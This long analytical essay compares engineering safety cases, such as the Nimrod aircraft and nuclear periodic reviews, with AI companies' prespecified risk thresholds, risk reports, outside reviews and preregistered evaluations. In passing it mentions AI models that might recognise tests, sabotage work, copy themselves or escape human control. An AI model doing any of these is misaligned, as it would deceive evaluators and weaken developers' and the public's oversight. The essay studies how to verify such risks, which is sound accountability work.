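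The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set out how severe this limit is in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Imagine that we know nothing about a program except that it has run for *t* hours without failing, and that we began by treating all failure rates as equally likely. The chance that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is then

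*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting a million. Designers of passenger aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take 3 billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as a very simple design, can justify more confidence before testing, but they did not think anyone could justify enough to make up for the missing hours.

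Even a long service record is useful only if it comes from the same version of the system, used in the same way, and if someone detected and recorded the failures. The Nimrod's record met none of these conditions well. The manufacturer added more hot-air piping in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. The review considers an overflow during refuelling the most likely source of the fuel that burned, so the aircraft's first 20 years in service were almost irrelevant to that danger. The RAF also flew its Nimrods much harder from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

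The record was not really clean, either. Crews had reported fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but people grew used to them. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Nimrods had flown for 30 years without a fatal fire of this kind, but escaping fuel and a source of heat, the two things such a fire needs, had both already caused trouble.

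If people notice only a fraction *r* of failures, a record of *n* trials with no reported failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/(*rn*). With 1,000 runs and one failure in ten noticed, the bound is 3%, instead of the 0.3% it would be if every failure were noticed. This is a particular problem for incident records of AI agents, because an agent's harmful actions can look like ordinary work. Developers also change their models often, and a record from the old version may not apply to the new one, or to the same model with new tools.

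### Submarines, reactors and borrowed software

The Royal Navy's submarine team made better use of a retrospective safety case. The oldest vessel was about 32 years old, and the case covered everything on board except the nuclear propulsion and the weapons, which already had their own safety cases. For the new Astute-class submarines, engineers were writing a safety case alongside the design and could use it to change individual components. They could not do that for submarines already in service. The team instead decided to look for weaknesses in the processes that had kept the older vessels safe.

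The team writing the submarines' safety case first studied what it should contain. They then wrote out each claim, for example that the risks from fire were tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and linked it to an argument and supporting evidence. Where the evidence was thin, they could plan more work. Some of the original documents seemed lost, but most were spread across different organisations' files, and no one person knew where all of them were. The team linked what they could in an electronic library and kept a log of hazards. For the gravest dangers, such as flooding, fire and loss of control, the safety case relied on a system of certificates with independent oversight, and on regular certification that each submarine was fit for a further period of service.

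The work revealed no dramatic new hazards, but it showed that parts of the navy's safety management needed formal rules, and it gave auditors a clear list of what the navy claimed to be doing. Brookes admitted that the team could not justify every detail of the whole submarine's design, whereas the Astute team would do so for its vessels.

This account comes from someone who worked on the project, and a search that finds no new hazards may not have been thorough enough. Like the Nimrod's assessors, the submarine team took some reassurance from years of safe operation. But it recorded what it could not show and treated the first version as the start of the job. BAE Systems, by contrast, presented its work on 40% of the hazards as finished when those hazards were still open.

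Operators of nuclear power plants in many countries repeat this kind of exercise, called a periodic safety review, usually every ten years. They compare an old plant with the standards a new one would have to meet. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency divides the review into 14 topics, including the present condition of the equipment, ageing, the plant's own safety record and lessons from other plants. Every shortfall against a modern standard counts as a finding, even if the plant met every rule in force when it was built. The operator must consider the findings together and either correct each one or justify leaving it. If a finding reveals an immediate and serious danger, the operator must act before the review is over.

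The operator does not choose when to hold the review or which standards to apply, so it cannot use either choice to get the answer it wants. This also gives an old plant a real chance of failing the review, which the Nimrod hardly had once everyone had decided it was safe.

Software poses a different problem, because engineers often have to use programs whose design they cannot inspect. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, describes a method they developed for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. All three worked at Adelard, which also made the software for the submarine safety case.

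The engineers write down what the whole system must do to be safe, before they choose any components. They then ask, for each possible design, how each borrowed program could fail dangerously and what would catch the failure. They might isolate the program from the rest of the system, check its answers with a second program, or add an alarm. They also compile an "evidence profile" for each program, made up of tests, analyses and experience from earlier uses. If the evidence is insufficient for the risk, the engineers must test or analyse the program further, restrict how people use it, or do without it. After installation, they collect fault reports, including those from other users, and revise the safety case when the software changes.

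Bishop and colleagues applied the method to DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises factories on preventing dust explosions. The program relied on several commercial products, including Microsoft Windows and a system for running programs written in Prolog. If the Prolog system produced faulty code, the team expected to catch it with a separate analysis of the code and two kinds of testing. The team also ran statistical tests to show that the program gave dangerous advice in no more than one consultation in 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 3,000 test consultations without a dangerous answer.

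The paper also gives a formula for how much long use should improve a program. Suppose the program has *N* faults when it goes on sale, and customers then use it for a total of *t* years. Users soon run into the faults that cause frequent failures, and the developer fixes them. Faults that almost never cause a failure may remain, but they do little harm. A fault that would cause λ failures a year has a chance of e^(−λ*t*) of going unnoticed for *t* years, so on average it still contributes λe^(−λ*t*) failures a year. That quantity is greatest when λ is 1/*t*, and it then equals 1/(e*t*). All *N* faults together contribute at most *N*/(e*t*), and the average time between failures is at least

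e*t* / *N*

With ten faults and 1,000 years of use across all customers, this comes to about 272 years. If each fault has to cause several failures before anyone fixes it, the figure is divided by that number of failures.

An upgrade can undo most of the benefit. If a new version introduces five new faults and customers have used it for only ten years in total, the guarantee falls to less than 5.4 years, however reliable the old version had become. Bishop and colleagues conclude that a product which keeps changing may never become more reliable overall, and may even get worse.

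### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believes the problem goes beyond careless work on one aircraft, as she argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). In a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, she wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what we already believe and overlook the rest (Leveson, 2014). Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will mostly find reasons to think so. She added that reviewers have the same bias, so a second reader may not help much.

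Leveson prefers rules that specify which analyses companies must carry out, based on what has gone wrong before. Such rules work like prespecification, because a company cannot leave out an analysis that makes its product look bad. She also doubts that regulators can check every kind of argument a company might invent. Norway had about 100 technical staff to oversee 105 offshore oil and gas installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

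Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate Britain's offshore oil industry after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agreed that confirmation bias is a problem and said this is why Britain and Australia have a strong regulator challenge every offshore safety case. He thought Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod, which he called a seriously flawed model. He cited a 2003 review of research in which some companies said writing a safety case had made them think systematically about their operations for the first time.

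Both acknowledge that there have been few rigorous studies of whether safety cases prevent accidents. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) goes further than Leveson by saying researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry, but reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. That is a fair defence of safety cases in general, but not of retrospective ones, which are started after development has ended. In *Measurement + Control*, another discussion on the same mailing list, a defender of explicit safety arguments wished that fewer retrospective cases supported Leveson's position.

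Wilkinson's answer also depends on how well reviewers challenge the safety case. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, approved reports that it had not read.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes building the argument around objections from the start. After each step of the argument, the people writing the case list the serious reasons it might be wrong and answer them before taking the next step. An answer may be a change to the system, evidence that the objection is mistaken, further support for a doubtful document, or a plan to monitor for problems once the system is in use. Independent reviewers then examine the whole case, and the writers revise it when the system or its use changes.

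Hawkins illustrates the method with an invented safety case for a pump that gives patients insulin:

| Objection | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pumps that the factory makes | Add evidence that the document is accurate |
| Someone may modify a pump and make it unsafe | Reject the objection, because tests show that nobody can tamper with the pump |
| Hospital staff may use the pump in an unplanned way | Show, once it is in use, that staff follow the guide |
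| The list of hazards may be incomplete | Justify how the team made the list, and collect reports of new hazards |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which are not on the list | Add the hazard to the list |

The objections stay in the finished document with the authors' answers, so readers can see what was considered and judge whether the answers are good enough. Hawkins wants the authors to raise objections themselves rather than leave them all to a reviewer who arrives when the work is finished. But authors who already believe in a system may think only of objections they can answer. The example is also hypothetical, so it cannot show how well the method works when there is money at stake.

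Some of these answers are much more expensive when the work starts late. Designers who find a serious flaw in a new pump can change the design, but the owner of an old fleet may have to ground it, and will be tempted to argue that the flaw is acceptable. Kelly calls the result an "apologetic safety case", which admits that something doesn't work as intended and then explains why this is all right.

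The Nimrod's assessors had already listed a fire around the hot-air pipes as hazard H73, so they did not need a new method to identify it. Hawkins's rule that authors must deal with each objection before moving on would have forced someone to look at the hazard again. But the MOD team did eventually look at it, and closed it by rating it "Tolerable". Preventing that would have required a reviewer from outside the team who asked for the evidence behind the rating and had the authority to keep the hazard open until the team produced it.

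## Have thresholds set in advance held up at AI companies?

A team will find it harder to call a hazard in its own work tolerable if it has already written down what it would not tolerate. AI companies have tried to bind themselves this way since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's policy is the most useful to follow because the company has published nine versions and a log of the changes.

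### The original promise

The policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of ability, such as helping people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to use a stated set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 added filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause training or delay the release.

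Anthropic decided in advance which level of ability would count as a threshold, how to test for it and what would happen if a model reached it. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required teams to test every three months, use 1% of computing power to draw out the model's abilities, and leave a sixfold margin of scale between the tested model and the threshold. The board approved the evaluations beforehand.

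In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that the promises would push its own staff to build safeguards sooner and that competitors would copy the policy. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. It left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined because it expected to know more by the time it needed them.

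Setting thresholds in advance has partly worked. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built increasingly accurate filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests first. In October 2024, it replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, according to the log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company explained that tests defined in advance may miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

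Anthropic admitted to some lapses during the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late and replaced the policy's autonomy tasks with ones it considered better. Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new autonomy tasks may well have been better, but outsiders can't tell a better test from an easier one without seeing results from both.

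The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy also downgraded a threshold. Until then, a model that could copy itself and keep operating on its own would have needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had originally chosen, called only for more testing. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

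On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. That may be right, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change long before it had a model to release.

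Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptably low, but it did not weaken any safeguard already in use. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry. For instance, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, but it only recommends security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it clearly leads every competitor, or if all its competitors can show strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

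The earlier promise also had exceptions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the second version of the policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency".

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, especially in biology. Its models now pass most of its quick tests, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low. Passing does not show that the risk is high either, because a model that answers questions about viruses well may still be little help to someone in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by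 the time such studies finish.

Governments had also done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped, and the company could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cited a report from RAND, a research institute, that called the strictest level of security "currently not possible".

These reasons do not all support the same change. If models pass a test that reveals little about the risk, the developer needs a better test, but it can still promise to act on a bad result. Anthropic had dealt with ambiguous results by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but the ambiguity weakened its case for action by governments and other companies. The case for dropping the pause rests much more on competition. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

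### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic has reworded one threshold repeatedly. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring every other danger sooner.

| Version | Date | What would count as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two levels: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or it can dramatically accelerate progress |
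| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | As before, but the doubling refers to progress in AI abilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles in a way that plausibly owes much to AI and seems likely to accelerate further |

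Anthropic gives an example of what it means by doubling. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double that rate would bring two ninefold gains, which multiply to make an 81-fold gain.

In July, Anthropic clarified that it would compare the rate of progress with that of earlier years, not with what the rate would have been without AI tools. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the year's gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools brought it back up to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains. But progress is no faster than in earlier years, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that the trend might then continue without accelerating. That makes sense for a threshold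 intended to detect runaway progress, but AI could be doing a very large share of the research before anyone declared the threshold crossed.

The timing of the February change is more troubling, because a threshold set in advance is supposed to stay in place when a model gets close to it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to set out the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold. Anthropic had already published a report of this kind on Opus 4.6, so it was not simply avoiding the work.

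### The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had kept more of the original structure when METR compared company policies in December 2025. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. Nine of the twelve companies in the comparison had conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, counting Anthropic's old policy.

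Both companies measure a model's effect against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI measures how much more its model helps would-be makers of biological weapons than the tools available in 2021 did, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. This prevents a developer from arguing that a model adds little danger because competitors have already released similar ones. But the thresholds don't include test scores. OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, so its staff have to decide which results would show that. xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, which are easier to check but may become outdated sooner.

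When OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for hacking, it believed it could provide the required safeguards. Similarly, Anthropic applied ASL-3 when the burden of doing so was reasonable. Neither case shows what a company would do if crossing a threshold meant a long pause.

### Which results would have changed their minds?

A threshold set in advance is of little use if outsiders don't know which results would show that a model has crossed it. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, accused the leading developers of failing to explain this. OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of its four biological tests, and OpenAI said models were nearing the top score on the fourth. The company still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, without saying what result would have put it above. Google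 DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores. Anthropic mentioned "thresholds" for many of its tests on Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what they meant.

Stein-Perlman also found that Anthropic had stopped mentioning a problem with one test. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company said that a set of biology questions had become so easy that they could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. In its Claude 4 report, it said only that the models scored below the test's threshold.

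Even a clear threshold can mislead if the developer changes how it counts successes. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. In some hacking tests, Meta drew out models' abilities so poorly that other researchers raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common such problems were.

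Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, more systematically compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Two of the researchers usually scored each test independently before all three discussed it, and they invited the companies to object. For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully met the standard. For another eight, at least one report met it partly, but none met it fully. No report met any of the other seven, even partly.

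The individual tests did worse than these totals suggest, since each report tended to include details that the others left out:

| Report | Criteria met at least partly, by test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for questions about laboratory procedures, 8 of 22 for long-form questions about biological risk |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

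One of the seven criteria that no report met was to state which results would have proved its conclusions wrong. This supports Stein-Perlman's main charge. STREAM came out after the reports, so the developers could not have followed it, but they did not need a published standard to say what would have changed their minds. Reed and colleagues picked reports that were among the most detailed of the time, so others may have been worse.

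The omissions made a practical difference. Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results and found that Gemini had beaten experts on three of the six tests and may have equalled them on the other three. OpenAI used an easier version of a virology test, in which the model picks a single answer, and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor, o1, which suggested no progress. When the test's creators asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

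Anthropic's 2026 reports partly answer the charge by explaining how the company gets from the evidence to its estimate of risk. In the August report, it divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims and lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. But Anthropic still admits in its policy that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's complaint about the missing failure rate for Opus 4.6 was much the same as Stein-Perlman's. OpenAI's decision on Astra at least shows that evidence can lead the company to move a model into a higher category.

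### Risk reports on models in use

Anthropic's main replacement for the old commitments is a regular report on the risks from models it already uses or sells, and the 2025 pilot was practice for this. Bowman and colleagues published the pilot with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR. Both teams could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and the company asked them whether each removal was justified. The authors then made some changes in response.

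Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must also describe any notable changes to its safeguards since the last report and review its decisions to use new models internally. The evidence in these reports is mostly retrofitted, but they follow a fixed schedule, so Anthropic cannot wait for a good moment to publish.

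In its first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risks from sabotage and from the production of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of such weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating for automated research. By June, METR could not settle the question with its own tests either, because running Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks did not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from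 Anthropic.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered the period up to 15 July, gave a higher rating for misalignment, as did the company's system card, but its most important correction concerned biological weapons. Anthropic had described its filters against these weapons as one of its main safeguards, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis for cybersecurity readers, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively revised its estimate of the risk, though to no higher than "low".

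The February estimate therefore relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off, much as the safety cases for old aircraft described the original design. A plan written in 2023 would not have prevented this. The company needed to check whether the filters were running. The next report gave it a reason to correct the record publicly.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with the August report that the risk of catastrophe had been low in mid-July. But METR thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that a month's delay between the coverage date and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. METR's review came almost four months after the coverage date.

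Reviewers' independence also depends on the terms they work under. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could remove passages from their review or veto it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. But readers cannot know whether a company would allow a much harsher review to be published.

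### What developers must do by law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code agree to define measurable levels of risk for each serious danger, based on their models' abilities. At least one level must be higher than any the model has reached, but the developer chooses where to set these thresholds.

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 gives developers extra time to comply for older general-purpose models. They have until 2 August 2027 to meet its requirements for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025, so they can lawfully assemble some of the required evidence two years or more after release.

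California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and decides whether a model has reached them. The state does not set the thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence because they have most of the technical expertise, while government bodies check what they say. Lawmakers hope to use that evidence to write better rules later.

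SB 53 gives a developer's promises some legal force. Anthropic, for example, has to follow its framework, but it can decide what its thresholds should be.

### The case for fixed thresholds and the case against

The best argument for fixing a threshold in advance is that a developer who raises it whenever a model exceeds it will pass every model, safe or dangerous, so a pass provides no evidence of safety.

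A public threshold also lets other people plan around it. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Habryka also thought the old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it, but he wanted it held accountable for doing so. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with admitting the change openly instead of quietly breaking the promise later, but thought its future commitments should count for less.

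Defenders of the change reply that setting a threshold early doesn't make it a good one. Anthropic's original threshold for self-copying models would have triggered expensive safeguards that the company later considered unnecessary. A threshold written before anyone understood the danger can also be too lenient. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy was never as binding as people believed, since Anthropic had always been free to revise it. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely, and has privately written down when a unilateral pause would be a good idea. Other people can't check a private plan, though it may help its author think clearly.

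Fixed thresholds can also distort the evidence. If crossing one would stop a company from selling its best model, the staff have a reason to decide that the model has not crossed it. Without lying, they can stop looking for better prompts or give more weight to the tests that the model failed. This is easiest when the evidence is ambiguous, as Anthropic says it often is. Williams and Freund thought the company was unlikely to pause in any case, and preferred an honest policy to a promise that it would not keep. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, but came to value the accompanying risk reports and list of public safety goals. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

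Version 3.4 does not entirely remove this incentive. Anthropic must have an outside review of a risk report if its models have crossed the threshold for AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The company judges whether both conditions apply. It has commissioned a review voluntarily, but it can avoid a required one by deciding that its models have not crossed the threshold.

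Developers could correct mistakes in a fixed threshold while keeping some of its protection. Anthropic already logs changes to its policy and the reasons for them, much as clinical researchers are supposed to declare changes to the outcomes they measure. A developer could also apply both the old and the new threshold to its next model and publish both results. If the results differed, readers could judge the reasons for the change knowing what it had allowed the developer to do.

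### Investigation before verification

Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, thinks the debate about checking companies' claims has started too late in the process. Cotra (2026) wrote in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that most claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the available tests. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less time judging finished safety cases and more time producing new evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risks and looking for many different ways to test them.

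This work is exploratory, so investigators cannot plan all of it in advance. They will follow leads and choose analyses after seeing data, which gives them the same opportunities for selection as any other researcher. To counter this, Cotra proposes that they publish their methods and as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Publication could also let other companies copy safeguards that work and let outside scientists judge the quality of the investigation. Cotra supports common safety standards but thinks people first need a shared understanding of the present risks and of how well companies' precautions work.

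METR soon attempted an investigation of this kind, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it extensive access to private data. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement on the points where Cotra wanted them to be able to form their own.

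## Can AI evaluations be registered before they are run?

Investigators who have to keep their evidence private can still register a plan, in advance, for how they will weigh it. Medical researchers do this for clinical trials, and the date on the plan is convincing because nobody can finish a trial before enrolling the patients. The date on a plan for an AI evaluation doesn't give this assurance, because anyone with access to the model can run a test overnight, read the results, and register a plan for the same test the next morning. The date would be genuine and the report would match the plan, even though the plan was written after the results were known.

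*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) points out that each extra attempt also costs very little. Researchers who write their own scenarios for AI agents can choose their design freely and rerun it cheaply. Psychologists can also design an experiment in many ways, but they have to recruit and pay people for each new version. Engineers can rerun a standard benchmark cheaply, but its questions and scoring are fixed.

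Vaccaro showed what that freedom allows by testing whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The test had 2,430 versions, with different models, prompts, questions and rules for handling extreme answers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three unrelated models that happened to agree and present them as proof that the finding was robust. A safety team writing scenarios to see whether an agent will misbehave has much the same freedom.

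### What a dated plan leaves out

*PREP-Eval*, the protocol from Carro and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators deposit their plan in a time-stamped repository at the end of the planning phase. They may change the plan later if they can justify the changes, and at the end of the evaluation they add a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

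Carro and colleagues recognise that someone could register a study that is already finished. They suggest letting outsiders comment on the plan, because a reviewer or auditor may ask for changes that the finished study did not include. This works better in a psychology laboratory, where the researcher would have to start again with new volunteers, than for a language model, where a dishonest evaluator can make the changes and rerun the test the same day. Reviewers would have to add something the evaluator could not have tried in private, such as questions that the reviewers write themselves and hand over only after the evaluator has deposited the plan.

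Two steps in the protocol also let results influence the plan. Evaluators run pilot tests after registration and may adjust the procedure in light of the results. Later, they explore the full data and may adjust the planned analysis before running it. Readers will know about the changes if the team records them properly, but a team that wants a severe test should run the planned analysis first and explore afterwards. It is also hard to tell how the protocol works in practice, because five of the six worked examples are existing studies that Carro and colleagues fitted to it afterwards, and the sixth is hypothetical.

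One suggestion is that a team state at the outset which tests it will use to check progress during development and which it will save for the finished model. This would help developers a great deal, because they could run the first set as often as they like without spoiling the second.

Vaccaro instead asks researchers to disclose private trial runs. The proposed template requires the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt, the settings, and the rules for retries and refusals. If a second model scores the answers, the plan must also include its version and instructions. Researchers must also state how many prompts they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one can be legitimate, but readers need to know about the others.

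This depends on researchers being honest and keeping good records. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that reporting checklists, which also depend on honesty, have limited effect because nobody checks the answers.

A cryptographic hash can show only whether the plan has changed since the hash was published. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A team can therefore publish the string today, keep the plan secret, and release the plan with the results. Anyone can then recompute the string and check that it matches. If the plan is short enough to guess, the team should add random characters to it before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise try likely plans until one matched.

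The hash shows that the plan existed on that date, but not whether the team had already run the test or how many other plans it had hashed. Someone could publish twenty hashes, run twenty tests, and reveal only the plan that worked. An outside body that holds the plans themselves can at least count them.

A locked plan also needs other safeguards to ensure that answers are scored well. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used locked registrations to test whether models could work out the laws of invented worlds, including one in which force equals mass times velocity. The answers were long and open to interpretation, so two language models judged each one, and a person reviewed any round in which the judges disagreed on more than a quarter of the verdicts. A pair of judges that was reliable for one invented world was not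 necessarily reliable for another, so a team could follow its locked plan exactly and still get poor scores.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues' method uses a model that the researcher cannot have queried, so nobody has to trust an account of earlier runs. Researchers first perfect their procedure on current models. They then register the prompts, settings, scoring rules and statistical test, along with a rule for which future models qualify. The result comes from the first qualifying model released after that date. Researchers cannot learn what the new model will do from trial runs on older ones, however many they have done.

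The rule for choosing the model has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply. It might set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score, or a limit on the share of unusable answers. With a vaguer rule, researchers could find a reason to reject any model that gave a result they didn't want.

To measure how well this works, Thomas and colleagues acted as a dishonest researcher on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In the first, language models judged whether a person or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews of scientific papers. The reviews dated from 2020, before powerful language models were widely available, so presumably none were written by AI. The dishonest researcher wants to report that AI writes many reviews, and succeeds if a model labels at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written.

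The second task used 100 pairs of food diaries, with each pair covering two consecutive days for one person. A model had to pick the day on which the person ate fewer calories. The dishonest researcher wants to claim that some treatment given between the two days made people eat less. There was no treatment, and calories were lower on the second day in about half the pairs. The researcher succeeds if the model picks the second day at least 53% of the time.

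The team tried 11 ways of setting up each task on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some set-ups contained a hint, such as a remark that polished writing can be a sign of AI. Others presented ten items at once or made the model's answers more random. Whenever a set-up produced a false effect on one model, the team checked whether it also did so on the next model released that gave usable answers.

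| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False effects on one model | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| False effects among all usable results | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |

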